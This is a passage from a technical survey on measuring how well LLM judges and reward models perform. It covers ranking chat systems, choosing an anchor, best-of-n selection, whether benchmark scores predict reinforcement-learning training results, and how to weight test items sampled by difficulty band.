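Brocai and Becker name other limits. They chose small models because larger ones came close to the ceiling on these texts, and both sets come from education, so the results may not carry over to chatbot leaderboards or factual questions. The essay ratings are coarse, and in 28% of essay pairs both essays had the same rating, although leaving those pairs out did not change the correlation for far pairs. They also expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and as people rank leading models that perform almost equally well.

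However, two systems can be equally good overall and still give answers of very different quality to the same problem. If each solves exactly the problems that the other fails, every pair of their answers differs widely in quality. Ranking closely matched systems therefore requires a judge that is accurate on close calls only if the individual answers are also close in quality.

### Ranking systems instead of answers

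A leaderboard ranks systems, meaning chat models or particular set-ups of them, by adding up verdicts on many answers, so it matters which systems a judge's errors favour. Suppose system X gives the better answer on 550 of 1,000 prompts and system Y on the other 450. A judge that is right 70% of the time, with errors that fall evenly on both systems, will credit X with about 520 wins and usually rank it first. A second judge is right 90% of the time, but all 100 of its errors favour Y, so it credits X with only 450 wins and ranks Y first. Adding more prompts of the same kind makes this wrong ranking more likely.

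Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, looked for this in real judges. They had 48 judges score the answers of 63 systems to the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard. Eight of the judges were reward models, and the other 40 were ten language models, each asked for a verdict in four ways. They turned each judge's scores into a ranking of the systems and compared it with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena's hard English prompts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

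The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reached 0.83, and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. The judges that did best on the original RewardBench, which scores judges on single pairs, were not always the best at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues warn that this comparison is imperfect because the language models used somewhat different prompts in the two tests and some reward models may have become tuned to RewardBench.

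They then measured two traits of judges, decisiveness and bias. A decisive judge exaggerates human preferences. For example, if human voters prefer one system to another 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tends to pick it more than 90% of the time. This resembles a high sensitivity in Xu and colleagues' model. A biased judge gives particular systems more or fewer wins than people do, even after a correction for decisiveness. Many judges shared the same biases. They often ranked Athene-70B first, and their median rank for GPT-4-0613 was 38th, although human voters put it 27th.

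A judge's ranking quality correlated with its decisiveness at 0.55 and with its bias at −0.56, and the two traits were almost unrelated to each other. Together they would account for a little under 60% of the variation in ranking quality. Part of this correlation arises because Gera and colleagues measured both traits and ranking quality against the same kind of human votes. A benchmark that reports only accuracy on isolated pairs can't measure this bias, however hard the pairs are, because it doesn't track which system wrote each answer.

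*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, that includes 16,038 human votes on pairs of answers from 20 chat models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the voters on 56.6% of pairs, the lowest of all the judges and reward models tested. A simple rule that favours the longer answer got 59.8%. Yet the Skywork model's ranking of the 20 chat models had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, compared with 0.34 for the length rule's ranking. The length rule consistently favours models that write long answers, while the Skywork model's many errors did not favour particular models much.

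Comparing judges by how they rank systems is noisy. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges' rankings of nine systems with human votes on 4,000 pairs of answers. Two judges had a Kendall's tau of 0.889, two had 0.667 and one had 0.167. Nine systems form only 36 pairs, so the difference between 0.889 and 0.667 comes from just four pairs of systems. All five values, even 0.167, were within the range expected if each judge's disagreements with the voters were random. The disagreements may not have been random, but nine systems are too few to distinguish a biased judge from an unlucky one by Kendall's tau alone.

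### Do reward models change places on hard prompts?

Preference Proxy Evaluations also reports results separately for hard and easy prompts, so it can be checked for reversals like the one between judges A and B. The reward models it covers date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, but any benchmark can be checked the same way.

A hard prompt does not necessarily produce a close call. Brocai and Becker point out that a prompt that challenges the chat models can make judging easier, because one model succeeds and the other fails. The results here fit that. The 14 reward models agreed with human voters about as often on hard prompts as on easy ones, averaging 61.0% of pairs from hard prompts and 60.6% from easy ones.

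The order of the reward models was similar on both subsets, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but 11 of the 91 possible pairs changed places. The clearest change involved two well-known models:

| Reward model | Hard prompts | Easy prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 63.9% (3rd of 14) | 61.4% (6th) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% (7th) | 63.2% (3rd) |

Whether this could be chance depends on how many pairs remained after Frick and colleagues dropped ties. The published percentages are consistent with 3,122 hard and 2,402 easy pairs. With those counts, Starling's 2.7-point lead on the hard prompts has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and Skywork's 1.8-point lead on the easy prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The swing from one lead to the other is 4.6 points, or 2.4 standard errors.

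That would be fairly good evidence of a real reversal if someone had picked these two models in advance, but they stand out from 91 possible pairs. Even if all 14 models were equally affected, the largest swing between any two would average about 2.4 standard errors by luck alone.

Across all 14 models, the change in accuracy from easy to hard prompts has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Sampling noise would produce the same spread if the models' errors were independent, and a standard deviation of about 0.9 points if their errors correlated at 0.5. So some of the changes may be real, but the published scores don't establish that any particular pair of reward models swaps ranks. Frick and colleagues could settle this with the models' individual verdicts, by counting how often one model was right where the other was wrong.

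### Choosing what to compare against

Many leaderboards compare each system with a single fixed one, called the anchor, because the number of possible pairs grows quickly as systems are added. The choice of anchor determines the quality gaps in the pairs the judge compares.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tried 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Five judges compared all the models with each other, which gave a full ranking to check against. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was a middling model, Gemma 3 27B, which produced a ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.957 against the full one. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.818. In general, anchors near the top or bottom did worse than those in the middle.

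A strong anchor does badly because it wins nearly every comparison. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts do little to show which of the losing models is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the two models get different verdicts against the anchor. Prompts were informative 45% of the time with o3 as the anchor, compared with 61% for the best choice, o3 Mini.

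This is consistent with the finding that far pairs matter most. Getting far pairs wrong badly distorts the ranking, but a judge that gets them all right can still leave neighbouring systems tied if it sees only far pairs. The earlier sample-size formula shows how many more prompts it takes to separate two systems when the anchor is far from both. Suppose the systems differ in quality by 0.2 units. Against an anchor as good as the weaker one, they win 50% and 55% of the time, and telling them apart takes about 1,600 prompts. Against an anchor 3 units better than the weaker one, they win 4.7% and 5.7% of the time, and it takes about 7,900.

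Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55-to-45 advantage on informative prompts with a one-sided test takes 617 of them. Getting that many requires 1,012 prompts in total with the best anchor and 1,372 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard v2.0 contains. They recommend comparing systems directly when there are only two or three, and otherwise trying out an anchor on a small sample first. Ten prompts were enough to identify the worst anchors.

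The choice of anchor can affect a ranking as much as the choice of judge. When the judges compared all pairs of models, the best judge's Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.18 higher than the worst judge's. Changing the anchor while keeping the same judge moved that correlation by 0.18 to 0.31. A team trying to rank its systems better may therefore gain as much from a better anchor as from a judge that scores higher on close calls.

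## What accuracy on hard items says about a reward model used for selection or training

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked chat models well despite its low accuracy on single pairs, but its ratings worked poorly for training. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each rate 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they trained a copy of Llama toward the answers with the highest ratings and away from others picked at random. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the trained copies and the original in 12,190 votes. The copy trained on Skywork's ratings scored 1173, no better than the untrained original at 1178. The best copy scored 1216, which means it would beat the Skywork-trained copy about 56% of the time.

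Across the nine reward models, accuracy on single pairs of answers best predicted the training results, while skill at ranking chat models had almost no correlation with them. Some of a judge's errors cancel out when it ranks models over many prompts, but those errors still matter when it picks one answer to one prompt.

### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, a judge or reward model keeps the answer it rates highest out of n answers to the same prompt. The answers usually come from the same model, so many are close in quality. If their quality follows a normal distribution, two answers differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The top two of four answers differ by 0.73, and the top two of sixteen by 0.48. This is the main reason to test a reward model on close calls before using it for selection.

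But the closest pairs matter least here, as they do in rankings. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example of four answers with quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that puts the best answer first and the other three in reverse order would score 0% on the three closest pairs but still select the best answer.

Landesberg measures success by recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the judge achieves. If scores and true quality are both normally distributed, recovery equals the correlation $r$ between them among answers to the same prompt, however many answers there are. The judge's accuracy on a random pair of those answers is

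$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A judge that gets two thirds of such pairs right therefore captures half of the possible gain, and one that gets three quarters right captures 71%.

Real reward models can do worse, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include one they overrate. Frick and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks with checkable answers. When InternLM2-7B-Reward chose among answers by Claude 3 Haiku, its choices averaged 56.5% correct with the best number of answers for each benchmark, but only 46.2% with 32.

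### A moderate correlation and a fifth of the gain

Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of the answers, one of them under different instructions, and a larger Llama model wrote the fourth. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data. Its recovery was 21%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

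The overall correlation of 0.47 is misleading because some prompts get better answers than others, whichever model responds. Differences between prompts make up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, which contributes about 0.06 to the overall figure (0.27 × √(0.19 × 0.26)). A judge that could not tell better answers to the same prompt from worse ones would still have reached 0.41.

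Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

For every judge, recovery is within 6 points of the within-prompt correlation, close to what the normal model predicts. The overall correlation overstates how useful each judge is but ranks all five correctly, whereas the within-prompt correlation reverses the order of Claude and GPT-4.1-mini. A team could therefore have relied on the overall correlation to choose among these judges, but not to decide whether selection was worthwhile.

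Easy comparisons inflate the results further. The data also included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. When Landesberg added these answers to the original test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at choosing among the four serious answers. If a system will only choose among serious answers, a test without the unhelpful answers gives a more realistic estimate of the gain.

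GPT-5 had difficulty partly because it used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied. When Landesberg instead asked it directly which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs, ties on those pairs fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. On the pairs that had tied under scoring even though their reference scores differed, GPT-5 chose an answer 98% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. So a judge can fail on close calls because its rating scale is too coarse, even if it can tell the answers apart.

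The 61% includes 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, and choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. When Landesberg ran every pairwise comparison among four answers, comparison did worse than scoring. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12% with comparisons and 26% with scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 69% with comparisons and 80% with scores. These samples are small, but they give no reason to expect that switching to comparisons will always help.

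Most of this evidence also comes from answers written by more than one model or under more than one set of instructions. In practice, the answers usually come from a single model under the same instructions. In a pilot with four answers of this kind, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was only 2%, but the pilot had 24 prompts, too few for a reliable estimate.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 selection

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models select answers. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model at an early stage of its training, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. For each prompt, they selected the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of its selected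 answers.

This is strong evidence that the benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones, but weaker evidence that it can separate close competitors. Malik and colleagues publish individual results for the 17 reward models they used to compare the old and new benchmarks. The correlation calculated from those results is 0.91 for all 17 models, but only about 0.65 without the three deliberately bad ones.

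They also chose a weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that choosing among them revealed little about the reward models. The 0.87 therefore applies to selection among answers that vary widely in quality. It doesn't show that the benchmark predicts selection among a strong model's more uniform answers, where the ability to tell similar answers apart ought to matter most.

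### The same reward models in training

Malik and colleagues also used the 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. PPO makes the model being trained, called the policy, more likely to write answers that the reward model rates highly. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy's score after training |
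|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, with similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, reward models with higher benchmark scores did not produce measurably better policies. The reward models' scores spanned almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, second from the bottom of the group.

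The three reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, but they barely improved the policy. One of the deliberately bad models improved it at least as much as any of the three. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the original policy, and the gap remained. They conclude that a reward model used for PPO should share its starting point with the policy.

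Low accuracy on the policy's initial answers can't easily explain this, because the best-of-16 test used answers by the same Tulu model. Training then moves the policy toward answers that the reward model rates highly, including ones it overrates. A fixed set of test items, however hard, contains few of the answers that the reward model will have to judge later in training. Malik and colleagues did not measure how accuracy changed during their runs, so a drop in accuracy during training is only a possible explanation.

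### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Accuracy also ignores how far apart a reward model scores two answers. A model that scores the better answer 0.01 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 5 points higher. The size of this gap doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order of the scores, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can matter a great deal in training.

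The simplest case they analyse is a policy with one adjustable number for each possible answer. Let $\pi(y)$ be the chance that the policy writes answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $q(y)$ its true quality, and let $\bar r$ and $\bar q$ be the policy's averages. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the original policy, average quality initially changes at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-\bar r)\,(q(y)-\bar q)$$

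If all the differences between a reward model's scores shrink tenfold, every pair keeps its order, so accuracy doesn't change, but quality rises ten times more slowly during training. For ordinary language models, Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the rewards among the policy's answers. An eightfold cut in variance doubles this minimum time.

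They tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated scores from the reward model ArmoRM as the true quality of answers. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from Pythia and from other models. They also built a sixth, which ranked answers in the same order as ArmoRM but with smaller gaps between scores. The table shows four of the six, with all rewards on a common scale.

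| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's order with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, improvement in quality correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on other models' answers at −0.51. In the first few passes, some of the trained reward models even worked better than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM defined quality in this experiment.

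The negative correlation with accuracy depends partly on the sixth model, which Razin and colleagues made slow on purpose. The other five don't separate the effects of variance and accuracy well, because their ranking by variance is the same as their ranking by accuracy on Pythia's own answers. Among those five, the reward model that was most accurate on other models' answers was the least accurate on Pythia's. This is a problem for benchmarks, and a hard test built from other models' answers could have the same problem.

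High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and its ratings rose the most, but it was inaccurate and quality did not rise to match. The best of the four models depended on the policy.

How much the spread of rewards matters also depends on the training method. Some methods divide each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for all answers to the same prompt, which would cancel a uniform compression of the rewards.

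### Scores near the ceiling

Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) used a method of this kind in *Nemotron-Cascade* and still found benchmark scores to be an unreliable guide. They built reward models from four sizes of Qwen2.5, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The reward models' scores on the original RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0% to 95.2%.

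The policy trained with the largest reward model had the best results on Arena-Hard after a correction for style, and scored about 3 points higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics test than the policy trained with the smallest. Training with the smallest reward model led to longer answers, which raised the Arena-Hard score mainly without the style correction. From their wider experience, Wang and colleagues report that a reward model with a low RewardBench score usually produced a poor policy, but the one with the highest score did not always produce the best. They suspect that small gains above 90% have little effect on training, and that a reward model's bias toward features such as length matters more.

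Harder items could help if saturation is the problem. On RewardBench's Chat Hard section, the largest Qwen2.5 reward model led the smallest by 4.6 points, compared with 2.0 on the ordinary chat section. But a wider spread of scores is useful only if the harder items also predict training results better, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

### Do the hard items carry the prediction?

Frick and colleagues' results make it possible to check this roughly, because they publish accuracy for several subsets of the human votes as well as the scores of the nine trained models. The correlations calculated from those figures are:

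| Pairs used to measure accuracy | Correlation with training results |
|---|---|
| All | 0.71 |
| Hard prompts | 0.75 |
| Easy prompts | 0.65 |
| Similar answers | 0.70 |
| Shorter answer won | −0.36 |

Accuracy on hard prompts seems to predict training results slightly better than accuracy on easy ones, but the difference comes from a single reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, both correlations are 0.78. Accuracy on pairs with similar answers, the subset most like close calls, predicts training results no better than accuracy on the full set.

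The last row suggests a risk in selecting items that reward models fail. The nine models averaged only 54.5% on pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer, compared with 61.4% overall, so a filter based on errors would collect many of these pairs. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored highest on them, at 62.7%, but the model trained with it scored lowest. With only nine models, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.36 runs from about −0.83 to 0.40, so the true relationship could still be positive, but these results give no evidence that the hard pairs improve the prediction.

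Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the outcome of training better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This is a reason for a test to cover many kinds of item rather than concentrate on the kind that most models fail.

For selection, Malik and colleagues' published scores allow a comparison between whole benchmarks. These are the correlations with best-of-16 results across the 14 reward models that were not deliberately bad:

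| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 results |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, checkable answers | 0.85 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 0.88 |

The harder RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-16 selection better than the original RewardBench, but the human votes, which nobody filtered for reward-model errors, predicted it best. This comparison covers fourteen closely related models, too few to rank the benchmarks with confidence, and the checkable part of Preference Proxy Evaluations shares sources with the best-of-16 tasks. Within RewardBench 2, the factual accuracy section predicted selection best across all 113 reward models, although the precise instructions section is much harder.

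All these comparisons mix difficulty with subject, source and format, so none of them shows whether the predictive power comes from the hard items. A much better test would take Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models, split the items within each section into easier and harder halves, and correlate accuracy on each half with the best-of-16 results. With that many models, a correlation of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.02, small enough to reveal a modest difference between the halves.

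## How to select, correct and report

A benchmark maker can fill a test mostly with hard items and still estimate how judges would do on the whole pool. To do so, the maker has to keep some items of every difficulty, choose them at random, and record each item's chance of selection. Statisticians call this a probability sample.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, drew samples from PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people rated a chatbot's answers from 1 to 100. Answers that people had rejected were about twice as likely to be drawn as the rest, and the ratings were averaged without correcting for this difference. The average was biased, and drawing more answers didn't remove the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. In a typical hard subset, the chances of selection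 differ by much more than two to one.

### The procedure

1. Write down the decision that the scores will inform. A judge that ranks chat models has to handle everything from obvious differences to near ties. A test for best-of-n selection needs several answers by one model to the same prompt. The maker should also decide how small a difference between judges would matter, because that determines how many items the test needs.
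2. Collect a pool that resembles this use, ideally real prompts picked at random, with answers from the systems that the judge will assess. Conversations that reached a reviewer because someone complained are a poor source, since nobody knows how likely the others were to reach one.
3. Measure difficulty with judges that will not appear in the ranking. Run each of them several times, so that one chance error doesn't make an item look hard, and sort the items into three to five bands by success rate.
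4. Draw items at random from every band, including the easiest, and record the sampling rate of each band. The rates can differ, so most of the test can still be hard.
5. Audit the labels, most heavily in the hardest band, where wrong labels gather. Reviewers should see neither the judges' verdicts nor the band.
6. Score the judges on fresh runs, showing each pair in both orders. The verdicts from the sorting runs don't count.
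7. Report each judge's accuracy in every band and its weighted accuracy for the whole pool, with standard errors.

Sorting items into bands doesn't require an IRT model, which is an advantage because IRT estimates from small panels are unreliable. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in simulations, and also when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

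Even with a large panel of models, selection can overstate how well the chosen items discriminate. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) split a collection of up to 192 models into random halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items. On the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one safety benchmark and 38% on another. Adding priors that limit extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

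Question writers' difficulty ratings are no substitute for testing the items. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) that the writers' ratings for GPQA Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 leading models.

Putting an item in the wrong difficulty band does little harm to the overall score. It makes the bands less distinct and the estimate less precise, but it doesn't bias the overall score, because the weights depend on the band the maker recorded and the rate at which the maker sampled that band. Both are known even if the item's true difficulty is not.

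*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes a method that splits questions into equal bands by difficulty, takes the question closest to each band's median as typical, and weights it by the band's share of the benchmark. This covers the whole range of difficulty with few questions, but the other questions have no chance of being selected. One question per band also doesn't show how much results vary within the band, so the sample alone isn't enough to compute a standard error.

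The easy bands need some auditing too, because each easy item will carry a large weight. If reviewers check 50 random easy items and find no wrong labels, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Reviewers should correct any wrong labels they find, and if they remove items that have no best answer, they should adjust the band's share of the pool. For example, if 20 of the 200 hard items in a pool of 1,000 have no best answer, the hard band shrinks from 20% of the pool to 180 out of 980, or 18.4%.

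### Weighting the bands

Suppose a pool has 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, and the maker tests judges A and B from the earlier example on 100 random easy items and all 200 hard ones. A does better on easy items and B on hard ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 100 easy items | 98 | 90 |
| Right on 200 hard items | 120 | 140 |
| Unweighted accuracy on 300 items | 72.7% | 76.7% |
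| Weighted accuracy | 90.4% | 86.0% |
| Standard error of weighted accuracy | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

Judge B leads by 4 points on the unweighted scores because hard items make up two thirds of the test but only a fifth of the pool. To correct this, the maker divides each result by the item's chance of selection. Each easy item had a 1 in 8 chance, so it counts eight times, while every hard item was selected and counts once. Judge A's corrected score is (98 × 8 + 120) / 1,000, or 90.4%, and B's is (90 × 8 + 140) / 1,000, or 86.0%. This method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator (1952). Here it gives the same result as averaging the accuracies on easy and hard items with weights of 80% and 20%.

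If band $b$ has share $W_b$ of the pool, and a judge scores $s_b$ on $n_b$ tested items from it, the standard error of the weighted score is

$$\sqrt{\sum_b W_b^2\,\frac{s_b(1-s_b)}{n_b}}$$

For judge A, the easy band contributes 0.64 × 0.98 × 0.02 / 100 to the variance and the hard band contributes 0.04 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 200. The sum is 0.000173, and its square root, the standard error, is 1.3 points. Nearly all of B's larger standard error comes from the easy band, where its 10 misses represent about 80 in the pool.

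These figures treat the pool as a sample from a larger population of similar items. NIST calls accuracy on that population generalized accuracy, and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which covers only a fixed set of questions. For accuracy on exactly these 1,000 items, the hard band contributes no sampling error because the judges were tested on all of it, and the easy band's variance shrinks by an eighth because they were tested on an eighth of it. The standard errors fall to 1.0 and 2.2 points, not counting any noise from verdicts that change between runs. Two judges can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a report should state which accuracy it gives.

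Judge A's 4.4-point lead is less certain than the table may suggest. The standard error of the difference is 2.8 points if the two judges' errors are independent within each band, and 2.2 points if their errors overlap as much as their scores allow. Even in the second case, the lead is only about two standard errors.

Testing more easy items would help. The next table keeps the total at 300 items and assumes independent errors.

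| Easy items tested | Hard items tested | Standard error of the difference, whole pool | Standard error of the difference, hard band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 2.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 200 | 100 | 2.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 240 | 60 | 2.4 points | 8.7 points |

In this case, a test maker who cares mainly about the whole pool should include about twice as many easy items as hard ones. Concentrating on hard items is worthwhile only if the difference between the judges on those items matters in its own right.

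The maker can reduce the error further by reusing the results of the sorting runs. Suppose one of the sorting judges got 92% of all 800 easy items right, but only 88% of the 100 in the sample, so the sample was 4 points harder for that judge than the whole band. If B tends to miss the same items, its 90% on the sample is probably too low as well, and the maker can raise it by up to 4 points. Kawano and colleagues describe this method, prediction-powered inference, and a version that estimates from the data how much of the correction to apply. If the sorting judge's results don't help predict B's, the estimated correction is close to zero.

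### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting can't correct for a band that has no items left. If the maker had discarded all the easy items, the hard band alone would show only that A's pool accuracy was between 12% and 92%, and B's between 14% and 94%. No formula can narrow these ranges without an assumption about the missing items. Filters that keep only a model's failures create this problem, since the items the model got right can never be selected. If the discarded items still exist, the maker can fix the problem by testing the judges on only 100 or 200 of them, chosen at random.

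Sometimes test items are lost unintentionally. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tests models on prompts rewritten in different people's styles. Some prompts produced no acceptable rewrite, which could leave too large a share of easy prompts. The paper groups the original prompts by the tested models' average success, then weights each group to match its original share. This corrects the balance between groups, but assumes that the surviving hard prompts are like the lost ones, which the survivors' results can't confirm.

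Weights also multiply the effect of faults in the items they apply to, so a mislabelled easy item in the example counts eight times. Weighting can't make up for kinds of items missing from the pool. For example, if the pool has no medical questions, the weighted results can't measure how a judge handles them.

Weighting removes a filter model's bias from the total score but not from the hard-band score. In an earlier example, two equally accurate judges scored 32% and 80% on the 200 items that a filter model missed. They would score 92% and 80% on the other 800 items, so both have a weighted accuracy of 80%.

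### Fluid Benchmarking

A test maker can adapt the test to each judge instead of giving every judge the same items. Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann et al.) starts with estimates of each item's difficulty and discrimination, based on earlier models' results. Every new model gets the same first item. After each answer, the method estimates the model's ability and picks the unused item with the highest Fisher information at that ability. A right answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong one to an easier item. The final ability estimate is the model's score, so models can be compared even though they answered different items.

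The test can stop after a fixed number of items or once the ability estimate is precise enough. Hofmann and colleagues tried stopping when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one language model, this took about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

The evaluation used six benchmarks and saved versions of six language models from different points in training. It measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. It also measured how much scores jumped between consecutive saved versions, since real ability should change smoothly.

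| Measure (lower is better) | Items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, IRT ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Average error in predicted rank | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation during training | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation during training | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, Fluid Benchmarking's adaptive selection barely improved the predicted ranks but halved the fluctuation. Fluid Benchmarking also had a lower average rank error than MAGI, a fixed hard subset of MMLU (8.3 compared with 14.5, both with 1,848 items). Models early in training fail most hard items, which is probably why a hard subset separates them poorly.

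Fluid Benchmarking also avoids many mislabelled items, because they tend to have low discrimination. In tests of 100 MMLU items, it selected an average of 0.01 known mislabelled items, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

The method has three drawbacks for judge benchmarks. First, it needs a large, current collection of earlier results. Items that every earlier model failed all get the same maximum difficulty, so a stronger model quickly reaches items that the method can't tell apart. Second, it uses a single ability scale, which can't show that judge A does better on easy items and judge B on hard ones. Third, it tests a judge on few pairs far below its estimated ability, but a judge that fails some of those pairs can badly distort a ranking.

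### Giving hard items more credit

Another option is to test every model on every item but reward success on hard ones more. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, present a method of this kind that earlier versions of the paper called RankLLM. It resembles PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. Each question has a difficulty score $\pi_q$ and each model a competency score $\pi_m$:

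$$\pi_m \propto \sum_{q\ \text{solved by}\ m}\frac{\pi_q}{S(q)} \qquad\qquad \pi_q \propto \sum_{m\ \text{failing}\ q}\frac{\pi_m}{F(m)}$$

Here $S(q)$ is the number of models that solved question $q$, and $F(m)$ is the number of questions that model $m$ failed. Each question's difficulty is divided among the models that solved it, and each model's competency is divided among the questions it failed. The method alternates between the two formulas until the scores converge. At each step it adds a small equal share for every model and question, which guarantees convergence.

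The researchers applied EIP to 30 models and 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. Its difficulty estimates matched the consensus of 20 people 90% of the time, compared with 50 to 53% for three IRT models. Individuals agreed with EIP much less often, from 37% to 74% of the time for the ten people whose results the paper lists. People and models often find different things hard, so a 90% match with human opinion is limited evidence that the estimates are right for models.

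The EIP ranking mostly followed plain accuracy, with a Kendall correlation of 0.85, so about 33 of the 435 model pairs changed order. In one of the largest changes, Qwen2-0.5B (20.2% accuracy) moved above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite (30.5%). Qwen had solved 5.5% of the hard questions and DeepSeek 2.4%.

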